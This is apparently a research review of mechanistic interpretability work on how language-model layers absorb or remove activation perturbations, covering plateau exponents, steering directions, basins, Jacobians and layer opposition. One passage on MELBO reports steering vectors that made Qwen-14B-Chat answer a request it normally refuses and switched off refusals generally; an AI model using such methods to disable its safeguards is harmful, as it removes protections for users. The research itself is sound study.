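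F can be any increasing function. The experimenters record where the response crosses a fixed threshold, and the sum inside F always has the same value there, so the shape of F does not affect the measured p. This means p does not measure how flat a plateau is. A network that does not respond to pushes shorter than 5 and responds strongly to all longer ones has a perfectly flat plateau, but its p is 2.

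In the main experiment, they rotate the activation by an angle θ towards the mixture cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂. Here u₁ and u₂ are the two candidate directions, after the experimenters have removed any part along the activation itself and made the two perpendicular. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the single directions, the model predicts that a mixture breaks the plateau when

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1.

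This curve is a superellipse when the two fractions are used as coordinates. It is a circle at p = 2 and bulges outwards as p rises, becoming a square when p is infinite. At p = 1 it is a straight line between the two single-direction points, so a mixture would break the plateau sooner.

To break the plateau, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a sin θ 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either direction alone. That is no increase at p = 2, about 5% at p = 2.3, 12% at p = 3, and at most 41% for any larger p. The difference is small in practice. With p = 2.3, if each direction alone broke the plateau at 20 degrees, the mixture would break it at about 21 degrees.

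Dividing by sin θ₁ and sin θ₂ is necessary because some directions are much more sensitive than others. If one direction breaks the plateau at 10 degrees and the other at 30, their equal mixture breaks it at about 13 degrees when p is 2. The mixture breaks the plateau later than the first direction does, even though the network does not treat either direction differently from mixtures.

### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

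At p = 2, the sum becomes δᵀAδ, where A is a matrix with one row for each dimension of the activation. The values of δᵀAδ add up to the same total for any complete set of perpendicular unit vectors. A network can therefore raise its sensitivity to some directions only by lowering it for others, and when features far outnumber dimensions, it can't raise its sensitivity to every feature direction.

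If three equally weighted features lie in a plane with their directions 60 degrees apart, the squared readings add up to 1.5 in every direction, so the features have no advantage over their mixtures. Unequal weights don't give every feature an advantage either, even when the features are perpendicular. If the network's sensitivity is 4 to one feature and 1 to another, it is 2.5 in the direction halfway between them, which is higher than for the weaker feature.

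An exponent above 2 makes it possible to favour many features, but doesn't guarantee it. In the plane with three features, the sum at p = 3 is 1.25 along a feature and 1.30 halfway between two neighbours. The sum is larger along a feature only when p is above 4. Feature directions overlap far less in a language model, which has thousands of dimensions, so a smaller exponent can be enough.

### A check on known features

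Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked their method on a version of the denoising network described earlier, whose features are known. They set its connections at random to 0, 1 or −1 instead of training them, then fitted two numbers, a gain on the input and a scale on the output. They also chose the share of non-zero connections that gave the lowest loss. The network had 1,024 neurons, and they tested it with 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features.

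Starting from an input with two features present, they pushed towards pairs of absent features and towards 60 mixtures of each pair. In one example with 8,192 features, pushes towards the single features left the plateau at lengths of about 4.1 to 4.3, and the push towards the equal mixture left it at 4.70. The mixture needed a push about 12% longer, which corresponds to an exponent of p ≈ 3. The exponent they fitted to an example pair in this network was 2.91. Over 80 pairs, the median exponent was between 3 and 3.4 in all three networks and was highest in the network with the most features. The median fell steadily to 2 as they rotated the directions away from the true features.

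This shows that the method detects feature thresholds when they exist. It can't show that training produces them, because the weights were random and the thresholds came from the tanh³ function. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give little importance to the exact exponents. The L⁴ network they presented a month later has trained weights, but it has no correcting layer to test the method on.

The toy model also shows that an exponent measured on pairs doesn't hold for mixtures of many features. If the formula with p = 2.91 held for all 8,192 features at once, a random direction would break the plateau at a length of about 15, but the random directions broke it at 5.93. This is probably because each neuron adds up small readings from hundreds of features, and these sums can pass a threshold that no single reading would reach. Interference in a real network may also come from many features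 at once, so the network may be less protected against it than the exponent for pairs suggests.

### Candidate directions

In a language model, the experimenters have to guess the feature directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim obtained their guesses in three ways.

A contrastive direction is the average difference in activation between prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" for gender. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computed this difference from a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. According to *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), vectors from a single pair don't work consistently across behaviours and prompts. Averaging over many pairs cancels much of what is peculiar to each pair. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026)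 points out that averaging can't cancel a property that regularly accompanies the concept. For example, if the prompts about rich people also use more formal language, the wealth direction will contain some formality.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made 33 contrastive directions, mostly from 30 to 36 pairs of prompts each. Fourteen stand for concepts such as tense, sentiment, honesty and wealth, ten for the change from English to another language, and nine for the change from English to a programming language. Of the 528 possible pairs of directions, they kept the 318 with a cosine similarity below 0.1, because making two strongly overlapping directions perpendicular would leave the second one pointing at something other than its concept. At most 45 of the 210 rejected pairs can combine two natural languages, because there are only ten natural-language directions, although Ferreira da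 Silva and Heimersheim state that most of the rejected pairs do.

MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors", finds directions without labelled prompts. It starts with a random vector of fixed length at an early layer and adjusts it by gradient ascent to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In the original 2024 experiments, very short vectors had no meaningful effect and very long ones could produce gibberish, but at some intermediate length, many produced fluent text with different content. Random vectors of the same length mostly led to rephrasings. One test trained 32 vectors on a single request that Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses. Most only reworded the refusal, but two made the model answer as if the request were about a fantasy game, and two switched off refusals more generally.

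But a direction can have a strong, meaningful effect without being a feature. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* started from a MELBO vector and found hundreds of others, all perpendicular to one another, that produced similar behaviour. It is very unlikely that they are all separate features for writing code.

For the SAE directions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used the 33 most active ones in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B. As controls, they used random directions, the directions along which activations vary most (found by principal component analysis, PCA), and averaged differences between unrelated activations.

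### Results in language models

In the main experiment, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturbed the activations of Gemma-2-9B at layer 2 and measured the change at layer 40. They started from the last-token activations of 30 five-token prompts from web text. For each pair of directions, they took the median response over these prompts, found where the mixtures crossed the threshold, and fitted the superellipse to about 33 points. The median error of the fits was below 2%.

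The last column of the table applies the formula for equal mixtures to the mean exponent.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Median p | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3% |
| Averaged random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | under 1% |
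| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | under 1% |

The confidence intervals come from resampling directions instead of pairs, which is the right choice because each direction appears in many pairs. The intervals for contrastive and SAE directions do not overlap with any of the controls. The interval for MELBO does overlap with them, so the evidence for MELBO is weaker.

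The PCA result rules out the explanation that contrastive directions score higher simply because activations vary a lot along them. The SAE result adds to earlier comparisons, which found SAE directions about as effective as differences between unrelated activations. Those comparisons measured how sensitive the model was to a direction. The exponent measures how much of that sensitivity the model loses when two directions are mixed, which can differ even between directions the model is equally sensitive to.

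A useful further test would measure the exponent for autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that these autoencoders score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. If their directions also had exponents above 2, the SAE result would be little evidence about whether training an autoencoder finds features.

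Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then varied the experiment by adding vectors instead of rotating, perturbing layers 5, 10 and 20, measuring at layers 30 and 35, and halving and doubling the threshold. They also replaced the distance between activations with cosine distance or KL divergence, changed the token position, and took prompts from English Wikipedia, Chinese Wikipedia and computer code. The five other models they tested had between 1.7 billion and 9 billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. In every case the mean exponent for contrastive directions was between 2.24 and 2.63. They give figures for these variations only for contrastive directions, so the comparison with the controls depends mainly on the Gemma results. As of early December 2026, nobody outside the original team appears to have repeated the measurement.

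The effect is consistent but small. If each feature had a fully independent threshold, an equal mixture of two would need a perturbation 41% larger than a single feature would. The mean contrastive exponent implies an increase of 6%, about 15% of that amount. For mixtures of two concepts, Gemma behaves much more like a network with one threshold for the overall size of a perturbation than like one with a separate threshold for each feature. Most of the plateau therefore seems to have little to do with individual features.

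### Could the true exponent be higher?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their exponents are probably lower bounds, because the candidate directions only approximate the model's real features. In the toy model, directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features had exponents of 2.3 to 2.6 instead of 3 to 3.4. When they rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions in Gemma towards random directions, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

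The rotation result agrees with their argument but adds little support for it. The exponent has to fall from 2.4 to 2.0 because random directions have an exponent of 2, and we would expect a smooth decline from any direction that starts above 2. The comparison with the toy model shows that true features could have an exponent of 3 or more, but how likely this is depends on how closely contrastive directions match features, which nobody knows.

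Another reason to expect the fitted exponent to underestimate p is that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim derive the superellipse by assuming that overlaps with all features other than the two chosen ones are negligible. When p is close to 2, many small overlaps can add up. Suppose Gemma-2-9B had 16,000 features with random directions and equal weights in its 3,584 dimensions. At p = 2.5, the other features would add about 0.71 to the chosen feature's own contribution of 1. They would add the same amount for every mixture, which would make the boundary rounder and lower the fitted exponent to about 2.25. The curve would still look almost exactly like a superellipse, so the good fits don't rule this out.

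### Directions that are blends of features

An exponent above 2 doesn't show that a direction is a single feature. Suppose one candidate is an equal blend of features A and B, and the other is an equal blend of C and D. At p = 3, a push of length 1 along either blend makes the sum 0.71, and the same push along their equal mixture, which contains all four features, makes it 0.5. A push along the mixture therefore has to be 12% longer to reach the same sum, exactly as if the two candidates had been single features. The response model gives this result for any two blends with no features in common.

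Random directions behave differently because each contains a little of every feature. Mixing two random directions gives another random direction, so the exponent is 2. Under the response model, the exponent therefore shows whether two directions are made of different features, regardless of how many features each contains.

This may explain a preliminary result that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention briefly. They searched for directions with the highest exponent, hoping to discover features, but found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 seems to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

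The directions in the strictest control are also blends. Each is the average of 30 differences between unrelated activations, the same number of differences as in a typical contrastive direction. The control shows that averaging differences doesn't by itself raise the exponent, but it doesn't show what effect a single difference between two real activations would have.

Suppose a model has 20,000 equally common features, and the difference between two activations contains 200 of them. Two such differences share only about two features, so the response model predicts nearly the same exponent as for single features. An average of 30 differences contains about 5,200 features, and two such averages share about a quarter of their features, so the predicted exponent is closer to 2. If single differences turned out to have exponents of 2.3 or 2.4, such values would no longer be evidence that contrastive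 directions come closer to the model's features than ordinary differences do. If their exponents stayed near 2, either the response model would be wrong or activations would share many more features than this example assumes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's existing method is enough to run this experiment.

MELBO directions raise a different problem, because the method selects for sensitivity. If it finds two separate peaks in the response, the response has to dip between them, which tends to put the exponent above 2. The peaks are still informative, because at p = 2 the response has no separate peaks, but MELBO's exponent doesn't independently confirm the contrastive result. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* steers models with the directions that a linear approximation of the layers amplifies most, and by one measure these work almost as well as MELBO vectors.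 This suggests that much of the sensitivity MELBO exploits is the kind that p = 2 describes.

### Thresholds without superposition

Even if contrastive directions were exact features, an exponent above 2 wouldn't prove that the model computes in superposition. Suppose a network has two features, each with its own neuron, and each neuron has a threshold. The features don't interfere with each other, but the exponent is infinite because the network reacts only when one of the two readings passes its threshold.

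The argument that p = 2 can't favour more directions than there are dimensions applies to a model's full set of features, but the experiment tested only 33 contrastive directions in a space with 3,584 dimensions, where a model could make them all perpendicular. Extending the result to tens of thousands of features is a reasonable guess. Counting features also isn't enough to establish computation in superposition. Li and colleagues point out that even when a layer has far fewer dimensions than features, several mechanisms are possible.

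Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim claim only that models need error correction that treats features specially if they compute in superposition, and that the exponents are consistent with this. An exponent of 2 for every candidate feature direction would have been evidence against the theory, although poor candidates could also have produced that result.

### Basins

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider that plateaus may come from broad basins of attraction, which are regions of activation space where later layers move different activations towards similar results. In this account, the network keeps the whole activation near a familiar pattern without a separate threshold for each feature.

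Finlayson and colleagues developed this idea in October 2026. They moved along an arc from one real activation to another and measured how fast the activation changed a few layers later. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, the change was slow near both ends and fast in between, as if a barrier separated two basins. There was usually no such barrier between artificial activations with matched statistics. A randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair at least 94% of the time.

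Basins can produce an exponent above 2 without any correction of single features. For example, an activation might sit in a basin with two flat walls at right angles, each at a distance of 1, with a basin for French text behind one wall and a basin for computer code behind the other. A push straight towards either wall reaches it at length 1, while a push halfway between the two directions reaches the corner at length 1.41. The exponent is then infinite, even though the walls belong to basins for whole activations rather than to single features. Rounded corners would bring the exponent closer to the measured values.

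Other shapes would have the opposite effect. Finlayson and colleagues mapped the basins for English, Chinese and Greek in Llama and found T-shaped barriers, with a large English basin and the other two languages sharing the remaining space. If a single straight wall separates English from both of the others, a push from English towards a mixture of Chinese and Greek reaches the wall sooner than an equally angled push towards either language alone, and the exponent is 1. Finlayson and colleagues did not measure exponents, so nobody knows whether this happens. Pairs of natural languages that pass the overlap filter would be good candidates for testing it.

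The model's behaviour after the plateau breaks may help to distinguish the two accounts. A large enough push along a mixture should switch on both features if their thresholds are independent, but should leave the activation in only one basin if the basins exclude each other. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gave Gemma the prompt "The other day I met someone who" and steered it towards both poverty and femininity. Gemma continued with a homeless woman who had no money. This favours independent thresholds, at least for wealth and gender, but it is only one sample, and the model could also have a basin for poor women.

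Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the network responds differently to candidate directions than to random or PCA controls, whichever account is right. This difference would remain even if plateaus turned out to have nothing to do with error correction.

### A curved surface

Their other alternative, mentioned earlier, is that later layers return displaced activations to a curved surface on which real activations lie. Pushes along the surface would then have a large effect, and pushes away from it would disappear.

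A flat surface would not explain the exponents, because if two directions lie in it, so do all their mixtures, and we would not expect the network to suppress the mixtures more. On a curved surface, moving along one concept may follow the surface for some distance, while a straight push towards a mixture leaves it. Later layers would then remove part of that push. This could raise the exponent above 2, but only if the surface curves noticeably before the push reaches the plateau-breaking angle.

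Such a mechanism would not need a fixed direction for each feature, because the directions along the surface would change from one activation to another. One could test this by computing contrastive directions from activations near the starting point. If the surface curves, these local directions should have higher exponents than the directions Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used, which were averaged over many prompts.

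## Finding which layers and components remove a perturbation

Whether plateaus come from separate thresholds, basins or a curved surface, some part of the network has to respond to the perturbation. Researchers look for that part in three main ways:

- They vary the layer where they perturb and the layer where they measure, to see how much each stretch of layers adds to the effect.
- They freeze a component, which means holding its output constant while the perturbation changes. If the effect disappears, it depended on how that component responded.
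- They compute a layer's Jacobian, which shows how the layer responds to a small perturbation in any direction. It is accurate only close to one particular activation.

### Freezing attention and MLP blocks

In October 2025, Shinkle and Heimersheim used all three methods on GPT-2 Large. They took prompts that differed only in the last token and moved that token's activation from one prompt's value to the other's. Even late layers sharpened the plateaus to some extent, so the plateaus have no single source.

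To compare attention and MLP blocks, they averaged each block's output over all steps of the path, then repeated the experiment with the outputs of either all the attention blocks or all the MLP blocks fixed at their averages. Fixing the attention outputs barely changed the curves, while fixing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely.

Attention could in principle have produced plateaus, because a softmax turns its scores into weights. If one token's score is far above the others, that token gets nearly all the weight, and slightly reducing its lead changes almost nothing. This effect did not matter much in GPT-2 Large. The finding also partly addresses the concern that attention restores lost information by reading it again from earlier tokens. An attention block fixed at its average output can't retrieve more information when the perturbation has destroyed more, but that output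 still contains whatever the block normally retrieves, which may help keep the result stable.

Averaging an MLP block's output over the whole path also mixes its outputs for the two prompts, so later layers receive a combination that no ordinary prompt produces. Artificial activations often lack plateaus, so this mixing may account for part of the loss. Fixing the MLP blocks at their outputs for the first prompt could test this, because activations near the first prompt's end of the path would then be almost normal.

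Shinkle and Heimersheim also tested a version of GPT-2 Large in which other researchers had replaced LayerNorm, the model's normalisation step, with a linear operation and then fine-tuned the model. The curves were almost the same as the original model's, so a model can have plateaus without normalisation. LayerNorm may still contribute to the plateaus in the original model, because activations there get shorter near the edge of a plateau, and the same perturbation changes the direction of a short activation more than that of a long one. The modified model also started from weights trained with LayerNorm, and its MLP blocks may have taken over part of LayerNorm's role during fine-tuning.

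Finally, they computed the Jacobian of each MLP block at every step of the path and summarised it by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm was low on the plateaus and rose sharply at their edges. This fits the freezing result, but the norm combines the sensitivity to all directions, so a block could have a high norm because of directions that the path never takes. Shinkle and Heimersheim note that multiplying the Jacobian by the direction of the path would be a more exact test.

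### How small effects compound

A sharp edge doesn't require any layer with a sharp threshold. Let t be the position of an activation on the path, with 0 for prompt A and 1 for prompt B, and suppose that every layer changes t to

3t² − 2t³.

This invented rule leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and moves every other point a little towards the nearer end. A point that starts at t = 0.3 moves to about 0.22, 0.12 and 0.04 over three layers. A point nearer the middle moves more slowly, from 0.45 to about 0.43, 0.39 and 0.34. Each layer multiplies the slope of the curve at the midpoint by 1.5, so after six layers the slope there is about 11, as steep as the steepest curves in Qwen2.

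All of this can happen without the perturbation itself shrinking. If the distance between the results for A and B triples at every layer, a point that starts 0.3 away from A is about 1.07 away after three layers, even though its relative position has fallen to 0.04.

The freezing experiment has the same gap. Suppose the activations for A and B are 10 apart, and the output of the MLP blocks is constant up to the halfway point, beyond which they add a vector of length 100 at right angles to the path. An activation 30% of the way along is still 3 away from A, so the network has removed none of the perturbation. But it is about 100 away from B, so the relative distance is 0.03. Freezing the MLP blocks would remove the added vector, the relative distance would return to 0.3, and the plateau would vanish, just as it did in GPT-2 Large. The experiment therefore shows that MLP blocks create the plateaus,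 but not whether they cancel perturbations inside a plateau or amplify differences at its edge. Plotting the absolute distance from A in the same runs would help distinguish the two.

### Following an injected vector

*Detecting the Disturbance* gives more direct evidence of removal. It reports that vectors injected into Llama 3.1 8B decay exponentially, which means that each layer removes about the same fraction of what remains along the injected vector. If each layer removed 10%, for example, about 12% of the injection would be left after 20 layers. This looks more like steady damping than like the rounding layer of Hänni and colleagues, which removes a small error in one step and leaves a large one in place.

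The study mainly tested whether the model can identify which sentence in its prompt received the injection. With injections in the first few layers, it picked the right one of ten sentences up to 88% of the time. With injections at layer 11 or later, it did no better than chance. *Detecting the Disturbance* attributes this partly to the decay, arguing that a late injection fades before the model can use it. This explanation is weak because an early injection passes through more layers and should fade more. The study also suggests that too few layers remain after a late injection to turn the signal into an answer, which is more convincing. In a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, the correct answer could be read from the last token's stream in 28% of cases at layer 4 and 72% at layer 20.

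The signal reaches the last token through attention. In all 32 heads (the separate units of an attention block) of the layer immediately after the injection, the last token's attention to the injected sentence rose more than its attention to any other sentence. A trace of the injection can therefore spread to other tokens while the injection fades at the tokens that received it.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that such a trace can persist into later layers and tokens. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector to every token of one of them at the first layer. They then trained a linear probe to identify that sentence from the layer 24 activation of the last token, which they had not perturbed. The probe was right 99.1% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Even before the model was trained, a probe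 was right 37.2% of the time. In other randomly initialised networks, with stronger injections, a probe still did better than chance at a token 256 positions after the list.

A perturbation that seems to fade may therefore have moved into other directions or to other tokens, and the results from untrained networks suggest that some such trace is normal in this architecture. But the vector in OLMo 3 was four times as long as a typical activation, far beyond any plateau, and a probe can read a trace too faint to affect the output. The experiment by Rubin and colleagues shows that information about a large perturbation survives, but it does not show that later layers fail to reduce a small one.

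### Rotating part of an activation

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) measured how well ten models recover from a perturbation. Guda set aside the direction that directly raises the predicted token's score, then found the directions along which activations differ most between prompts. These directions form a subspace of about four dimensions. About an eighth of the way through each model, Guda randomly rotated the part of the activation that lies in this subspace.

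The rotation turned that part by about 102 degrees on average. By the second-to-last layer, the angle between the perturbed and clean versions fell below 2 degrees in all seven dense models. The other three, Mixtral and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Their angles were between 1.8 and 4.7 degrees, but on a more varied set of prompts the angle in the larger GPT-OSS model was still about 30 degrees.

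Guda interprets this as repair by later layers, but an angle can shrink without any repair, for the same reason that cosine similarity can rise. Suppose the rotated part has length 5. Turning it by 102 degrees creates a difference of length 7.8. If later layers then add the same vector of length 300 to this part in both runs, the final angle is only about 1.5 degrees, although the whole difference is still there. Residual streams grow with depth, but we can't tell from the angles alone whether this part grows enough to explain the result. The length of the difference at each layer would show how much of it the layers had removed.

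Larger perturbations had lasting effects. When Guda scrambled nearly all the remaining dimensions at the same depth and kept the activation's length unchanged, the KL divergence averaged 2.8, compared with 0.05 for the small rotation, and only 6% of the generated texts stayed identical. Scrambling at about 70% of the depth had a broadly similar effect, though somewhat more texts changed at the first word. If later layers could repair damage this large, scrambling early should have done much less harm than scrambling late.

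### Hardware faults

Huang and colleagues injected bit flips into Phi-3.5-mini, a DeepSeek model and Gemma. In all three, flips in the last three or four layers did more harm than flips in earlier layers. They take this as evidence that later layers correct early faults.

If later layers do correct these errors, though, they prevent only a minority of the wrong answers that the faults would otherwise cause. Without faults, Phi-3.5-mini scored 85.2% on the science questions. Faults in any of the first 29 layers lowered its score by 3.0 to 3.9 points, and faults in the last three lowered it by 4.8 to 5.0 points.

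Growth of the residual stream could also explain the difference. A bit flip changes a number in proportion to its size, so a flip that doubles an entry creates an error of 1 if the entry is 1 in an early layer and 20 if it is 20 in a late layer. Where layers' outputs get larger with depth, a late fault does more damage to the final activation even if no layer corrects anything.

Within the last layer, the location of the fault mattered more. An MLP block first expands the activation into a larger set of neurons and then reduces it to its original size. On a set of yes-or-no questions, faults did the least harm in the output of the expanding step and the most in the output of the reducing step, where they lowered Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy from 84.0% to 76.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that expansion spreads an error out and averages it away, while reduction concentrates it. A simpler explanation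 is that an error in the expanded activation still passes through a nonlinearity and the reducing step, whereas an error after the reducing step goes straight into the residual stream, with only the final normalisation and the output step left.

The size of the error mattered most. In the 16-bit format they used, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 32,768, while flipping the lowest bit changes a number by at most 0.1%. Flipping the top exponent bit reduced accuracy on the same questions to 62.8%, but accuracy stayed above 80% for every other bit. If the clean stream has a length of 50, one entry of 32,768 makes normalisation shrink all the other entries about 650-fold. The next block then receives almost none of the original information it would need to correct the error.

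### Where perturbations grow

A layer's Jacobian shows whether small perturbations grow or shrink there. Researchers usually describe it by its singular values. Each singular value σ belongs to one input direction, and a perturbation along that direction becomes σ times as long. If a perturbation has components α₁, α₂, … along these directions, its new length is

√(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂² + …).

If a layer has singular values of 1.5 and 0.5, a perturbation of length 1 divided equally between the two directions comes out with length 1.12. It grows even though one of its two components shrinks by half.

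Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, computed singular values for residual units in two image classifiers, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110. In most units, a large share of the singular values were 1, because the residual connection passes many perturbations through unchanged. But every unit they show also had some values above 1, so perturbations could grow along the corresponding directions.

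They then added random noise or an adversarial perturbation of the same length to images and tracked these perturbations through ResNet-110. They had computed the adversarial ones to make the network misclassify the image. Both kinds mostly grew in the first two stages. In the third stage, the random perturbations shrank, while the adversarial ones jumped in size near the end, where they lined up with the direction of the largest singular value.

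This seems to conflict with the GPT-2 Large result, where early layers sharpen plateaus the most, but the two experiments measured different things. Rothauge and colleagues measured the distance between the perturbed activation and the clean one, while Shinkle and Heimersheim compared that distance with the distance to another prompt's activation. In the invented example above, a perturbation grows by the first measure and shrinks by the second. Language models may also amplify perturbations early on, as Jaca and colleagues found.

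The third stage comes closer to error correction, because it reduces noise while preserving, and even amplifying, differences that affect the class. But it may just be completing the classification, since a classifier has to discard most of what distinguishes two pictures of a cat. Removing a perturbation is also easier in this architecture than in a transformer. Each residual unit applies a ReLU after adding its contribution to the stream, so it can delete a perturbation by setting an entry to zero, whereas a transformer layer has to add the opposite vector.

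### Layers that oppose their neighbours

Transformer layers write such opposing vectors even when nobody has perturbed the network. Patrawala and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) computed the cosine similarity between the contributions of every pair of layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. It averaged about −0.2 between neighbouring layers, and the opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model. Contributions from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed partly in the same direction.

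The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. If two neighbouring contributions are equally long, a cosine similarity of −0.2 means the second cancels 20% of the first. The cancelling part accounts for only 4% of the second contribution's squared length, so most of what the layer writes does not reverse its neighbour's contribution.

For independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, cosine similarities have a standard deviation of only 0.016. Using this as the baseline exaggerates how unusual −0.2 is, because real contributions concentrate in fewer directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, between 500 and 800 directions account for 80% of the variation in a layer's contributions. Patrawala and colleagues therefore also compared one layer's contribution at one token with the next layer's contribution at a different token. These similarities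 averaged −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033, which puts −0.2 about six standard deviations below the mean. The result also can't be explained by one layer always writing the same vector and the next layer always erasing it, because the average for the mismatched pairs would then be clearly negative too.

Training produces the pattern. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through pretraining and appeared between some middle layers at 21%, after about 500 billion tokens. It then spread and grew stronger. It developed similarly in two OLMo 2 models.

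MLP blocks do most of the reversing. Their outputs oppose those of the MLP block one layer earlier and of the attention blocks just before them. Attention outputs oppose earlier MLP outputs but tend to reinforce one another. MLP blocks also create the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. This is not strong evidence that the two effects share a mechanism, because MLP blocks contain most of a transformer layer's nonlinear computation.

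The amount of reversal varies from token to token. Patrawala and colleagues counted the pairs of neighbouring layers with a cosine similarity below −0.1. In Llama, a line break had 12.4 such pairs on average and the word "sustainability" had 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation generally scored high. Each additional 1,000 tokens of context added about one pair. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that tokens need more reversal when their meaning depends on what came before. Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because "Jul" and "Today" each occur exactly 100 times in the 100 texts, with the same number of pairs every time. Both words probably come from an identical header in every text, in which case each amounts to one observation repeated 100 times.

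### Doubling a layer's contribution

Two neighbouring layers could write opposite vectors because both respond to something earlier in the network. To test whether the second layer responds to the first, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's contribution, a, before the second layer received it. They added αa to the stream, so α = 1 doubled the contribution and α = −1 removed it.

The larger *a* was, the more strongly the second layer opposed it. The cosine similarity changed almost linearly with α, though the opposition usually began to weaken when α rose above 2. In some early layers, removing *a* made the similarity positive, which means that the second layer wrote part of the missing contribution itself. This may be related to self-repair.

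The experiment establishes that the second layer responds to what the first layer wrote. The second layer's opposition grows in a nearly straight line as the first layer's contribution goes from zero to double its normal size. We would not expect this from a layer that uses thresholds to remove interference. The limit above α = 2 is a kind of saturation, but it begins only when the contribution is about three times its normal size, far more than the interference a correcting layer would have to remove.

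### Eigenvalues near −1 and 0.5

The second layer might weaken the whole of a by the same fraction, or it might remove some parts and keep others. Patrawala and colleagues used the layer's Jacobian J to find out. A small perturbation Δ leaves the layer as about Δ + JΔ. They replaced J with its symmetric part,

J̄ = ½(J + Jᵀ),

whose eigenvectors are perpendicular directions that together span the whole space. Along each of them, an eigenvalue of −1 means removal, 0 no change and 0.5 growth by half.

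For each contribution a, they took the 50 eigenvectors that contributed most to it. They did this for 50 cases where the second layer opposed the first and 50 where it didn't. In the opposing cases, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and around 0.5, so the layer completely reversed some parts of a and strengthened others. In the other cases, they clustered around 0. This is good evidence that the response is selective, but the 50 directions together account for little more than 15% of the contribution's squared length.

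The symmetric part also hides something. It describes how much of the response lies along the perturbation and ignores any response at right angles to it. Consider a layer with two dimensions and the Jacobian

J = [−1, −2; 2, −1],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Its symmetric part has the eigenvalue −1 in every direction, which looks like complete removal. But if the perturbation (1, 0) enters this layer, (0, 2) remains in the stream. The layer has cancelled the original perturbation and written another one, twice as long, at right angles to it.

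An eigenvalue of −1 therefore doesn't show whether the layer shrinks a perturbation or only turns it, and the same doubt applies to the shrinking projection in *Detecting the Disturbance*. The singular values of I + J would resolve this, because they measure the full length of what remains in the stream, as in the analysis of image networks. If they were well below 1 for the directions that the layer seems to remove, the layer would be shrinking those perturbations.

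The Jacobian is also a local approximation, with an error of about 5% when Patrawala and colleagues changed a by less than a tenth. The claim that a layer fully reverses part of its neighbour's contribution relies on this approximation for a much larger change, although the nearly straight line in the doubling experiment gives it some support.

### Correction or revision

When a layer corrects the output of the layer before it, there is no clean run to compare against, because both layers' contributions are part of the normal computation. It is also odd that one layer keeps writing what the next erases, since training shaped both.

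Patrawala and colleagues propose that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes the ones that don't fit the context. They call this the propose-and-reject hypothesis. In the number "1,808,202", a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the token "202", and the next layer, which can gather more context through attention, might then remove the wrong ones. The hypothesis fits the selective Jacobian and the larger counts late in a text, but they say they did not test it. One test would be to train probes for the candidates and check whether the wrong ones appear after one layer and vanish after the next.

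Alternatively, the first layer's output may be temporary working material that the second layer uses once and then erases. This would explain why the first layer wrote it, but the erased material would not be an error. The output could also contain interference, and erasing that would be error correction in the sense of Hänni and colleagues.

Another possible explanation is overshooting. Most transformer blocks receive a normalised input, which doesn't show how long the residual stream is or how large their contribution needs to be. They might therefore add too much, and the next layer might remove some of it. Patrawala and colleagues find this explanation insufficient, partly because the pattern persists in OLMo 2, which normalises the outputs of its blocks instead of their inputs, so the blocks receive the stream at its actual length. The mixture of reversed and strengthened directions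 is also hard to explain by overshooting alone.

A further control would help separate revision from a general tendency to damp whatever enters a layer. An experimenter could add a vector with the same length as a but taken from another token, or a random vector with realistic variances, and measure how strongly the next layer opposes it. If the layer opposed all of these about equally, it would be damping perturbations in general. If it mainly opposed the previous layer's own contribution, ordinary revision would be more likely. The Jacobians provide weak evidence of some general damping, since about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are negative, but many of these may be too close to zero to matter.

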